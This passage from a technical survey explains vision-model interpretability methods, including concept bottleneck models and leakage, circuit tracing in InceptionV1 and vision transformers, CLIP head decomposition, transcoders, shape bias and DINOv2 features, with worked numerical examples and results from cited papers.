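This gives 0.5 for "ox" and 1.1 for "horse". A person who sees that the "mane" is actually long grass behind the animal can set that score to 0. The logits become 2.6 for "ox" and −1.0 for "horse", so the label changes to "ox". Researchers call such a correction a concept intervention. CW-Net puts a concept layer into a self-driving car.

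The idea is older than deep learning's success, but Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, made it competitive with ordinary networks. They trained the two parts in three ways. An independent bottleneck trains $f$ on the true concept values. A sequential one trains $g$ first and then trains $f$ on its predictions. A joint one trains both together and minimises

$$L_y + \lambda \sum_j L_{c_j}$$

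where $L_y$ is the loss on the label, $L_{c_j}$ the loss on concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. The models graded arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using 10 concepts such as bone spurs, and identified 200 bird species using 112 attributes.

| Model | Knee X-rays (typical error in the grade) | Birds (share wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
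| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues simulated these corrections with stored labels, so no doctor took part. The bird results are also optimistic because Koh and colleagues replaced noisy attribute labels with a majority vote for each species, which gave every bird of a species the same attributes. A "corrected" wing colour is therefore the species' typical colour, even if the individual bird looks different.

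One joint model for the X-rays gave concepts very little weight ($\lambda = 0.01$). Replacing its concept scores with the true values slightly increased its error. Its final layer had evidently learned to use information in the scores other than the concepts.

### Bottlenecks without human labels

Few datasets have labels for concepts such as bone spurs or wing colours. Label-free bottlenecks, which began to appear in 2023, usually use a language model to list useful concepts for each class and CLIP to score how well each concept fits an image. The lists can be poor. For example, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that the lists for skin lesions included "warm to the touch" and "medical report".

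De Santis and colleagues, at MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan, instead take the concepts from the network they want to explain. Their method, M-CBM, trains a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations. They show GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI, 10 images that activate a feature and 10 that do not, and it proposes a name for the concept, which cannot be a class name. It then labels the concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images. A new concept layer is trained on these labels, and a linear classifier predicts the class from the concept scores. For ImageNet, this produced 2,648 concepts at about 16 cents each.

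To compare methods fairly, De Santis and colleagues fix how many concepts an explanation needs. A concept's contribution to a class is its score multiplied by its weight, ignoring the sign. They count how many of the largest contributions it takes to reach 95% of the total, and tune each model until this number averages 5, 10 or more. These are their accuracies at 5 concepts, followed by the average over six levels from 5 to 30:

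| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| LF-CBM (language model and CLIP) | 58.1% / 71.1% | 61.4% / 67.6% | 62.2% / 69.1% |
| DN-CBM (features of CLIP ViT-B/16) | 48.1% / 66.2% | 43.9% / 56.1% | 60.2% / 70.0% |
| VLG-CBM, modified (language model and object detector) | 69.1% / 72.3% | 64.6% / 72.6% | too costly |
| M-CBM | 73.7% / 74.2% | 72.8% / 75.5% | 72.2% / 73.6% |

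M-CBM leads throughout the comparison, though De Santis and colleagues ran it themselves. The model uses an average of five concepts for each prediction, not counting others that supply up to 5% of the contributions, although MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* describes it as using only five each time. In the same article, De Santis acknowledges that uninterpretable models still perform better.

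The accuracy gap also limits M-CBM as an explanation of the original network. The two models differ by four percentage points on ImageNet, so they must disagree on at least 4% of the images. The concept names are uncertain too. When De Santis and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's marks with human labels for the bird attributes, they agreed 69% of the time, although the human labels are also unreliable.

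*Concepts from Representations* (2026) describes a similar method for CLIP that uses a language model to discard concepts that describe the background. Discarding them may produce a better classifier, but a user then can't find out with this method whether the original network relies on a concept like "grass".

### Leakage

A concept score is usually a number between 0 and 1, and the predicted label often depends on its exact value, not just whether it is high or low. Suppose a dataset has four equally common animals, two with horns (ox and goat) and two without (horse and pig), and the "horns" score is always 0.95 for an ox, 0.85 for a goat, 0.15 for a horse and 0.05 for a pig. Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept accuracy is 100%. But the score also identifies the animal, so a flexible final layer can predict the label from it. This is called leakage, which means that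 the score carries information about the label that the concept itself does not.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025) describes how this could harm a patient. In its example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but spread is not one of the concepts, so the model may learn to encode signs of it in the tumour grade score. A clinician who corrects the grade would then unknowingly alter the information about spread too.

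Their main measure compares how much the predicted score $\hat{c}_i$ and the true concept $c_i$ reveal about the label $y$:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

$H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and the mutual information $I$ is how many bits of uncertainty about one quantity are removed by knowing another. With four equally common animals, $H(y)$ is 2 bits. Knowing whether an animal has horns removes 1 bit, but knowing the leaky score removes both bits, so the leakage is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. A companion measure does the same for the information that concept scores contain about each other.

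High accuracy does not rule out leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two bottleneck models on images of simple 3D shapes, with different weights on the concept loss. Both predicted every concept and label correctly. When the researchers replaced all the concept scores with true values, one model still predicted every label correctly, but the other's accuracy fell to about a third. Across eight datasets, the leakage measure had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.84 with this kind of drop in accuracy.

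However, a model can have a low leakage score without using its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a variant called ECBM scored 0.002, compared with 0.052 for a standard bottleneck, because it predicted the label from the image rather than from the concepts.

Label-free bottlenecks often have no true concept values to compare with, so researchers instead replace the concept names with random words and rebuild the model. De Santis and colleagues used phrases such as "bird pizza". With these phrases, the original version of VLG-CBM still came close to the accuracy of the unrestricted network while using only one or two concepts per prediction. It looked for each concept only in images of the species assigned to that concept, so learning "bird pizza" was almost the same as learning the species. The comparison above therefore uses a modified version that looks for every concept in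 all images.

Large bottlenecks can leak even without this flaw. If a layer has $n$ activations and the bottleneck has $n$ concept scores, each a different linear mixture of them, the final layer can undo the mixing and recover all the activations, whatever the concepts are named. In practice, about half as many concepts as activations can be enough. In M-CBM for birds, real concepts gave more accurate predictions than random words at three to five concepts per prediction, but the two were similarly accurate from about ten upwards.

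### The price of a clean bottleneck

The simplest way to prevent leakage is to round each concept score to 0 or 1 and train the final layer on true concept values. In the farm example, this removes the leakage completely, but the model can no longer tell an ox from a goat, so its accuracy drops to 50%. The loss of accuracy depends on how much information the concepts leave out. In the test by Parisini and colleagues, a final layer trained on true values identified every bird species when it had all the attributes, and its accuracy was 83.6% when a significant fraction of them were removed.

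Softer remedies reduce accuracy less but also remove less leakage. Increasing the weight on the concept loss reduced leakage, though never to zero, and very high weights made the models worse at their task. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises extra information in the concept scores. Its models became more accurate with every group of concepts corrected, whereas models with rounded bottlenecks started with far lower accuracy and improved slowly at first. Using fewer concepts per prediction also helps. On birds, restricting explanations to five concepts lowered LF-CBM's accuracy by 13 percentage points compared with its average over all levels, while M-CBM's fell by 0.5 points.

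Some designs represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number. These concept embedding models often match the accuracy of unrestricted networks. Parisini and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing up to 90% of the bird concepts left the models' accuracy essentially unchanged, so most of that accuracy can't have depended on those concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga, whose earlier work introduced concept embedding models, argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that some leakage is desirable because concept lists are nearly always incomplete. If a list for animals lacks "scales", a strict bottleneck will struggle to recognise reptiles. He calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly to corrections, and he proposes training models to predict well when all their concepts have been corrected. Parisini and colleagues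 conclude instead that a task with an inadequate concept list is unsuitable for concept-based models.

The disagreement is partly about what the concepts are for. Benign leakage is acceptable to someone who wants to give a model hints, but not to an auditor who wants to know why the model produced a label, because the displayed scores leave out part of the reason. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that if the list of concepts is incomplete, it cannot fully explain the predictions of even a model without leakage. That seems too strong for a rounded bottleneck, where the displayed values completely determine the label, even if the label is often wrong.

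### Does the concept cause the output?

A probe that finds grass in a network's activations shows only that the information is there. TCAV also measures how the output responds to a change in the activations. Kim and colleagues tested it on networks trained on photographs with captions written in them, some of which were wrong. They estimated how much each network relied on the captions by removing them and measuring its accuracy. The TCAV scores for "image" and "caption" closely followed these estimates.

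With ordinary photographs, it is harder to know what the vector represents. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first. If this vector raised the score for "suit", the cause might be pinstripes rather than executives. As with pixel gradients, sensitivity also differs from contribution. For a cow on sand, the "ox" score can be highly sensitive to grass even though the photograph contains none.

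In a strict bottleneck, by contrast, the concept score certainly affects the label, since the final layer has no other input. But De Santis and colleagues point out that the prediction of the concepts remains a black box, so a "horns" score may depend on the pasture in the background. Koh and colleagues tested a similar case by pasting each bird species onto its own type of background and changing the backgrounds at test time. The joint bottleneck got the species wrong 48% of the time, compared with 63% for a standard network, because species with different backgrounds share attributes. But its concept error was 7%, more than double the 3% on the original photographs, which suggests that the backgrounds affected some concept scores.

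An edited image can test both steps. If someone removes only the horns from a photograph of an ox, both the "horns" score and the "ox" score should fall. If the "horns" score stays high, it isn't measuring horns in that image. If the "horns" score falls but the "ox" score doesn't, the model relied little on horns to label that image.

Such tests show how a model uses a concept, but not whether the concept causes the outcome in the real world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which accompanies arthritis but does not cause it. A concept bottleneck model can use swelling to grade a knee correctly, and correcting a wrong swelling score can improve the grade, but neither is evidence that reducing the swelling would cure the arthritis.

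## Tracing how features are computed

A concept test can show that the "ox" score depends on horns, but not how the network detects horns from pixels. Researchers study this by looking for the circuit responsible, then interfering with it to check whether it works as they think.

### How InceptionV1 builds a curve detector

In a convolutional network, the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights that a person can look at. *Zoom In* claimed that people can find meaningful algorithms in such weights and used the curve detectors of InceptionV1 as a test case. A companion article, *Curve Detectors*, describes them as a modest step beyond the edge detectors that most researchers already accept. Artificial curves are also easy to generate for experiments.

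Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, traced how the network builds its ten curve neurons over five layers. Edge filters feed rough line detectors, which feed cleaner line detectors and early curve detectors, which in turn feed the curve neurons. At each point along its preferred curve, a curve neuron has positive weights from the line detectors that match the curve's direction there.

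A simplified filter for an arch (∩) has three positions in a row. At each position, the layer below has one detector each for rising, flat and falling lines, and the filter weights them as follows:

| Position | Rising | Flat | Falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Middle | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The neuron adds up its inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. An arch rises on the left, is flat in the middle and falls on the right, so the result is 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2. A straight flat line gives 1 − 1 = 0. A bowl (∪) gives −1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = −2, which the ReLU turns into 0.

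Rotating this pattern of weights produces detectors for other orientations. The curve neurons in InceptionV1 are roughly rotated copies of one another, and so are many of the neurons that feed them. Because of this symmetry, researchers have about 50 times less to explain.

To test this account, Chris Olah wrote a program that filled in the roughly 50,000 weights of a handmade network without looking at the original values. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues showed both networks synthetic curves and found that the handmade neurons responded much like the original ones across a range of radii and orientations. However, the handmade network could not handle varied colours and textures as the original does.

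The test was demanding because a vague understanding would not have been enough to write the weights, and few interpretability claims have passed one like it. But it shows only that the algorithm can detect simple curves, and InceptionV1 may also detect them in other ways. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* later found curve features at orientations that had no dedicated neuron, so an account based on the ten neurons omits part of what the network computes about curves.

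### Putting CLIP's attention heads into words

Weights alone say less about a transformer, because attention moves different information for every image. But each attention head and MLP only adds to the class token, so researchers can split the final output into what each one added. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, did this for OpenCLIP, a family of openly released CLIP models:

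$$M(I) = P z_0 + \sum_{l,h} c_{l,h} + \sum_l P m_l$$

Here $M(I)$ is the vector for image $I$, $z_0$ is the class token's starting value, and $P$ is the linear map into the space that images and texts share. The vector $c_{l,h}$ is the contribution of head $h$ in layer $l$, already mapped into that space, and $m_l$ is what the MLP in layer $l$ adds. Since every term lies in the shared space, one can compare a single head's contribution with an encoded sentence.

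Most of these terms mattered little. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced all the MLP terms with their averages over ImageNet, accuracy fell by only one to three percentage points. Doing the same for all but the last four attention layers also had little effect. The MLPs and early layers still matter indirectly, because the late heads use their outputs.

To describe a head, Gandelsman and colleagues collected 3,498 sentences from ChatGPT and wrote an algorithm, TextSpan, that picks the sentences whose directions account for most of the variation in the head's output. Suppose a head outputs the vectors (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, −1) for four images, and the candidates are "red" at (1, 0), "orange" at (0.8, 0.6) and "striped" at (0, 1). The dot products with "red" are 3, −3, 3 and −3, which have a variance of 9. The variance is 6.1 for "orange" and 1 for "striped", so the algorithm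 picks "red". It then removes the red direction from the head's outputs and from the remaining candidates, which prevents the list from filling up with near-synonyms. "Orange" is now (0, 0.6), with a variance of 0.36, while "striped" still has a variance of 1, so the algorithm picks "striped" next.

In ViT-L, the method produced coherent lists of sentences for many of the 64 heads in the last four layers. One head's list is about numbers, and its top sentences mention six subjects, four people, and the numbers 3, 10 and 15. Other heads have lists about colours, shapes, letters, textures or places, such as "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea".

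Gandelsman and colleagues then kept only the part of each head's output that 60 sentences could express, and replaced the rest with its average. The model's ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.3% to 72.8%. A small drop is partly expected, because a head in ViT-L can vary its output in at most 64 directions and 60 sentences cover nearly all of them. The ChatGPT sentences also preserved accuracy better than common words or random directions at every list length tested, down to 10, which is more informative.

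One can also split each head's contribution by image position. For a photograph of the Eiffel Tower, the patches showing the tower contributed most to one head's "Photo taken in Paris, France" direction. As with other maps built from late patch tokens, the information in these tokens may have come from elsewhere in the image.

The head descriptions also had a practical use. Waterbirds is a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land, and models tend to mistake a water bird on land for a land bird. Gandelsman and colleagues picked out the heads whose sentences concerned places and replaced their contributions with averages. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the model does worst, and compared the result with the best of five attempts at removing ten random heads:

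| Heads removed | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

Removing the heads required no retraining. For ViT-L, removing the location heads produced a 25-point improvement, compared with 10 points for removing random heads. The largest model gained only six points, so some of the background information probably reaches the output by other routes.

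Not every head has a clear role. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that some heads may have no coherent function, that the pool of sentences may lack the right description for them, or that some make sense only in combination with others. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) applied TextSpan to six models and found that larger ones were generally easier to interpret. TextSpan works less well on ResNet-based versions of CLIP, which have only a few attention heads, at the end of the network. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) reports that each of those heads has to represent several concepts, and therefore splits the output further, into contributions from pairs of a neuron and a head.

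### Ablation and activation patching

The sum above measures only what an attention head adds directly to the output. To include its effect on later layers, researchers change the head's output while the network is running and recompute the layers after it. The simplest such test is ablation, which removes a component. For example, when researchers removed a vision network's neuron for right-facing animal heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

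An ablation replaces a neuron's output with another value, and the result depends on which value is used. Suppose a neuron outputs 4 for every image. Setting it to 0 may ruin the "ox" score even though the neuron carries no information about the image, whereas replacing it with its average changes nothing. But averages can also mislead. If a neuron outputs 0 for half of all images and 8 for the rest, its average is 4, a value that later layers normally never receive.

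Activation patching instead takes the replacement activation from a second image. A researcher runs the network on a clean image, such as the cow in the pasture, and on a corrupted one, such as the same pasture with the cow painted out. Copying a component's activation from one run into the other tests whether that component carries information that differs between the two images.

The effect of copying an activation between runs can depend on the direction. Suppose two heads each output 1 when horns are present and 0 otherwise, and a later unit computes $\min(1, a + b)$ from their outputs $a$ and $b$. Copying $a = 0$ from the corrupted run into the clean one leaves the unit at 1, because the second head still outputs 1. Copying $a = 1$ from the clean run into the corrupted one raises the unit from 0 to 1. The first head is therefore sufficient for the unit's response but not necessary. If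 the unit instead computed $\max(0, a + b - 1)$, which requires both heads to output 1, the first head would be necessary but not sufficient.

### Circuits of connections in vision transformers

Patching can also test single connections. A head may send useful information to one later component and irrelevant information to another, and ablating the whole head can't separate the two. *Seeing Through Circuits*, by Nina Żukowska and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, introduced Vi-CD, a method that searches for circuits of connections, or edges, in vision transformers.

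The method treats the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. An edge runs from each node to every node that receives its output. To limit the number of edges, all heads in a layer share one input node, which leaves about 2,000 edges in ViT-B.

The search starts with 128 correctly classified images of one class, such as zebras, and a copy of each in which software has cut out the animal and filled the gap with plausible background. If $r_u(x)$ is what node $u$ adds for the clean image $x$, and $\tilde{x}$ is the corrupted copy, then node $v$ receives

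$$\text{in}_v = \sum_u \big[\, i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x}) \,\big]$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ is in the circuit and 0 otherwise. At first every edge is in the circuit. Vi-CD goes through the edges one at a time and switches each to the corrupted version. If the score for "zebra" hardly changes relative to the other classes, the edge stays switched, and the search moves on to the next.

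Żukowska and colleagues measured faithfulness as the accuracy that remains when only the circuit's edges carry information from the clean image. On a supervised ViT-B, circuits with roughly 200 edges, fewer than 10% of the total, had nearly perfect accuracy. Equally accurate circuits from the best competing method, which estimates each edge's importance from gradients, were about ten times as large. Results for OpenCLIP were similar.

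These figures have two limitations. The other 90% of edges still carry everything in the corrupted image, including its background. The accuracy also counts only images of the target class, so a circuit that favoured "zebra" for any input could score well. A further experiment partly addresses the second limitation by showing that the combined circuits of two classes could tell those classes apart without further training.

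The choice of corrupted image also determines what a circuit can contain. Żukowska and colleagues deliberately kept the background, so edges that carry only background information are the same in both runs and drop out. They regard this as an advantage because the circuits then reflect the object. But if a network recognises cows mainly by the pasture, its "ox" circuit will leave out the pasture. An auditor looking for spurious cues would have to corrupt the background instead.

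The circuits partly reflected similarities between classes. Those for two breeds of corgi shared more edges with each other than with the circuit for a revolver, which overlapped most with those for rifles. But repeated searches for the same class, using different images, found circuits that only partly matched. Their overlap, the number of shared edges divided by the number in either circuit, was between 0.6 and 0.8. Two circuits of 200 edges with an overlap of 0.7 share about 165. The overlap was higher when the searches used more images.

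Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences to redundancy in the network. For example, the search could remove whichever of the two horn-detecting heads above it tests first, because the other still works, and then have to keep the other. If they are right, a published circuit is one of several that would have worked, and the network may use edges that the circuit leaves out.

### Steering with circuits

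A circuit that really drives a behaviour should also allow someone to change it. Żukowska and colleagues tried this on typographic attacks, in which a word written on an image makes CLIP give that word as its answer. They looked for the circuits that carry the effect of the text by comparing images with and without it. For each component $j$ in such a circuit, they averaged the difference in its normalised activations to get a direction $v_j$, and removed that direction from its output $h$:

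$$h' = h - \alpha\, \text{ReLU}\left(\frac{h \cdot v_j}{\|v_j\|^2}\right) v_j$$

The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The ReLU ensures that nothing happens when the output points away from the text direction. These are the average results for OpenCLIP on ImageNet, before and after steering:

| Text on the image | Attacks that succeed | Accuracy with text | Accuracy without text |
|---|---|---|---|
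| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Words along the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

Żukowska and colleagues chose the steering strength at which attack success fell by 90%, so their finding is the small loss of accuracy at that strength, about one percentage point for text on the image and seven for text along the border. Steering the same number of edges outside the circuit did not reduce attack success until the model's accuracy had badly deteriorated, which is good evidence that the attacks work through the circuit. But the experiments cover 13 words already known to be effective as attacks, and the circuits were extracted for those words, so the experiments don't show how well the defence works against other words. Dyslexify, a related defence, ablates whole attention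 heads.

The evidence is weaker in a second test, where a model matched images to captions, some of which had weapon-related words inserted. Steering with circuits for three kinds of gun reduced the rate at which harmless images retrieved these captions from 11.7% to about 5%. Steering with random edges reduced it to about 9%, so roughly 40% of the improvement did not depend on finding the right circuit.

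### Replacing MLPs with cross-layer transcoders

An edge in these circuits shows that one component affects another, but not what information passes between them. Transcoders are meant to fill this gap for MLPs. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, with a few active features in between, so it can replace the MLP in the network.

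In a cross-layer transcoder, the features found at one layer can also help to predict the outputs of all later MLPs. If $z_i$ holds the feature values at layer $i$ and $W^{i \to j}$ translates them into a contribution to layer $j$, the prediction is

$$\hat{y}_j = \sum_{i \le j} z_i W^{i \to j}$$

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained such transcoders on CLIP's image encoder, with 128 active features per token at each layer in the versions below. On average these accounted for 90–95% of the variance in the MLPs' outputs. Errors can build up when one replaced layer feeds the next, so accuracy after replacement is the harder test. These are results on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes:

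| MLPs replaced | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 84.3% |
| Last 2 of 12 | 80.6% | 84.4% |
| Last 5 | 80.4% | 84.3% |
| Last 9 | 75.4% | 82.6% |
| All 12 | 68.9% | 80.9% |
| All 12, for the class token only | 80.9% | 84.0% |

The transcoders can thus replace the late MLPs but not the early processing of patches, at least in ViT-B/32. They may have done well on the class token partly because the test was easy. Gandelsman and colleagues had found in similar models that even a constant could replace the MLPs' direct contributions with a loss of one to three points.

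A replacement model can also nearly match the original's accuracy while making different predictions. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, using transcoders in place of every MLP for the class token left the accuracy of ViT-B/32 almost unchanged but changed 10.4% of its predictions. Doing the same for the patch tokens changed 35.2% of predictions. Someone who uses the replacement to explain a particular error should first check that it makes the same error.

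Chatzoudis and colleagues used the sum to estimate how much each layer contributes to a given MLP output. If two layers contribute (3, 0) and (1, 2), the predicted output is (4, 2), which has a squared length of 20. The dot products of the contributions with the prediction are 12 and 8, and dividing them by 20 gives the layers shares of 0.6 and 0.4. For patch tokens, each MLP's output came mostly from features at its own layer. For the class token, the shares were spread across many layers, and several early layers had shares at least as large as the last layer's.

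They tested these shares by changing the prediction for the last MLP. On ImageNet-100, removing the top-scoring layer's contribution lowered the accuracy of ViT-B/32 from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the top four layers preserved the original accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the two changes had nearly the same effect. Accuracy was 59.7% after removing the top layer and 60.0% when keeping only the top four, compared with 61.3% for the full prediction. The comparison also lacks a control in which a randomly chosen layer is removed.

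Even accurate shares may not describe how the original network computes its outputs. Information from an early layer stays available in later ones, so similar features can appear at several depths. A transcoder could predict the last MLP's output from features at layer 2 even if that MLP uses a version modified by layer 9. Transcoders also replace only the MLPs, so they don't explain the attention heads, which move information between patches. Chatzoudis and colleagues say that tracing complete circuits would require accounting for attention too.

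### From one class to the whole network

Each of these accounts covers a small part of what a network does. The curve circuit concerns ten neurons in one network, and the published tests of combined circuits in ViTs involve pairs drawn from ten easily distinguished classes. Vi-CD has to patch every edge at least once, so a single search in ViT-B requires about 2,000 passes over 128 images, or about 260,000 image evaluations. Repeating the search 20 times for each of 1,000 classes, to see which edges are stable, would take more than five billion evaluations.

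More computing power would not remove every obstacle. A thousand circuits of 200 edges each must overlap in a graph of 2,000 edges, so most edges would belong to many circuits, and a list of edges would not explain how the network keeps the circuits' signals apart. Each circuit also describes the network's behaviour only on the images used to find it. If a rare sticker on a road sign made the network use different connections, a search on ordinary photographs of signs would not find them.

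## How objects and scenes are represented

Researchers have used these methods to study what vision networks represent about a photograph, such as a cow's shape, outline and distance from the camera, and which patches belong to the cow.

### Shape and texture

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) tested the then common view that convolutional networks recognise objects by combining edges into more and more complex shapes. They used images whose shape and texture belong to different classes. In one, they used style transfer to give a cat the skin of an elephant. A standard ResNet-50 labelled the image "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9%, and its next two most probable labels were a lemur and a black swan.

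The usual score for such cue-conflict images is the shape bias:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Suppose a network classifies 1,000 of these images and names the shape's class for 150, the texture's class for 350 and some other class for 500. Its shape bias is 150/(150 + 350), or 0.3. This ratio excludes the 500 other answers, so a network can have a high shape bias and still get most of the images wrong.

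When an image's shape and texture indicate different classes, ResNet-50 typically classifies it by texture 70–80% of the time, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), whereas people strongly prefer shape. But when Geirhos and colleagues trained the same architecture on a stylised version of ImageNet, in which texture no longer predicts the class, it learned to rely on shape. Its reliance on texture therefore came at least partly from the training data.

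Some later models are much closer to people in shape bias. In 2023, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported a shape bias of 87% for ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, compared with about 96% for people. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes a way to raise shape bias without a larger model, by making training imitate how a child's vision develops.

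These scores also depend on how the test images are made. In the cat picture, elephant skin fills the background as well as the cat, so the image contains far more evidence for the texture than for the shape. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) replaced the backgrounds with white and then gradually restored the texture. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly as the background texture returned. In *Visual Anagrams*, removing the background texture from the test images raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images did.

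The images don't fully separate shape from texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows examples where outlines from the texture's class are still visible. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) notes that the human participants answered by choosing icons, which may have encouraged them to match shapes. The test also covers only 16 familiar categories. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) used unfamiliar shapes and textures as well, and found that trained models chose by shape more often than untrained ones.

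Classifying a cat with elephant skin as an elephant is an error that a person would not make. But shape-bias percentages depend on the images used as well as the network, and a network can have a high shape bias because it ignores texture, even if it doesn't represent shape well.

### Borders, depth and position in DINOv2

Cue-conflict tests measure only a network's answers. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) catalogued what DINOv2 represents internally in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. They trained an SAE with 32,000 features on the tokens of DINOv2's base model. The SAE used about eight features per token and accounted for more than 88% of the variance in the activations. They also required every dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real activations, which makes repeated training runs more likely to find the same features.

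To find out which features serve which task, Fel and colleagues used linear probes for classification, segmentation (outlining objects) and depth estimation. If $w$ holds the probe's weights for one output, such as "rabbit", a token's score is approximately

$$w \cdot x \approx \sum_k z_k \,(w \cdot d_k)$$

where $z_k$ is the activation of feature $k$ and $d_k$ its direction. The importance of a feature is its average activation multiplied by $w \cdot d_k$. A feature with an average activation of 0.5 and a product of 0.8 has an importance of 0.4. This measures how much a feature adds to the score on average, so a feature with the same activation in every image could rank high without helping to tell images apart.

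The three tasks mostly relied on different features. Segmentation used features for borders, and all of the 50 most important ones were active along the outlines of objects. For depth, Fel and colleagues altered images to remove some cues and keep others, for example by blurring away shadows, and measured how the important features responded. Many of the features fell into three groups:

- lines that converge in the distance
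- shadows and gradual changes in light
- sudden changes in the amount of fine detail

Without any measurements of distance, DINOv2 learned cues similar to those people use to judge depth with one eye. Some of its features, however, responded to a mixture of cues.

Classification drew on a wider range of features, including a kind that Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere". These features are active across much of the image but not on the object, and become inactive when the object is removed. In the cow photograph, such a feature would be active on the pasture only if the cow was present. A heat map would highlight the grass, so an auditor might wrongly conclude that the model relied on the background. The auditor could check this by painting out the cow, because a true grass feature would remain active.

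Fel and colleagues interpret these features as a form of negation, roughly "the object is present, but not here". An "Elsewhere" feature may instead just be a copy of the information about the object that attention spreads to other patches. This simpler explanation also fits their examples, which include rabbits, foxes and cats.

DINOv2 also represents each patch's position, but less precisely in later layers. A linear probe could recover a patch's exact position up to layer 8 of 12, but its accuracy dropped sharply after that. By the last layer, the positional information lay close to a plane. Three of the 32,000 features were active throughout the dataset, and they indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image.

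Later layers generally represent more abstract properties than early ones, but Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) found that features in deeper layers stabilised earlier in training. For *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, they trained SAEs on the class token at many stages of the transformer's training.

### Which patches belong together

A network could represent horns, hide and hooves without representing which of them belong to the same cow. Psychologists call the grouping of features into objects "binding", and some researchers have doubted that vision transformers can do it without a special mechanism.

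Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested this with a probe that takes two patch tokens, $x$ and $y$, and estimates the probability that they belong to the same object:

$$p(x, y) = \sigma(x^\top W y + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts the score into a probability, and training finds the matrix $W$ and the constant $b$ from labelled photographs. The formula multiplies entries of one token by entries of the other, as attention does when it compares a query with a key. A probe that only added up the entries did much worse.

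On DINOv2-Large, the probe was right for 90.2% of pairs. Always answering "different" would have been right for 72.6%, because most pairs come from different objects. The information was easiest to read from layers about three quarters of the way through the network. In a test image with several red cars, middle layers distinguished the individual cars, while later layers increasingly grouped them together.

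Li and colleagues also took the part of each token that the probe uses and shuffled it among the patches of an image. Shuffling it across all patches lowered a standard score for outlining individual objects from 35.1% to 28.2% and raised DINO's training loss from 0.62 to 0.67. This suggests that the model uses the information, but shuffling may have disturbed other information in the same directions. Li and colleagues say that they did not establish a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

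The 90.2% may also overstate how well the model represents whole objects. Two patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe can do well by linking neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probability for two patches of the same object changes with the distance $d$ between them, and fitted the curve

$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

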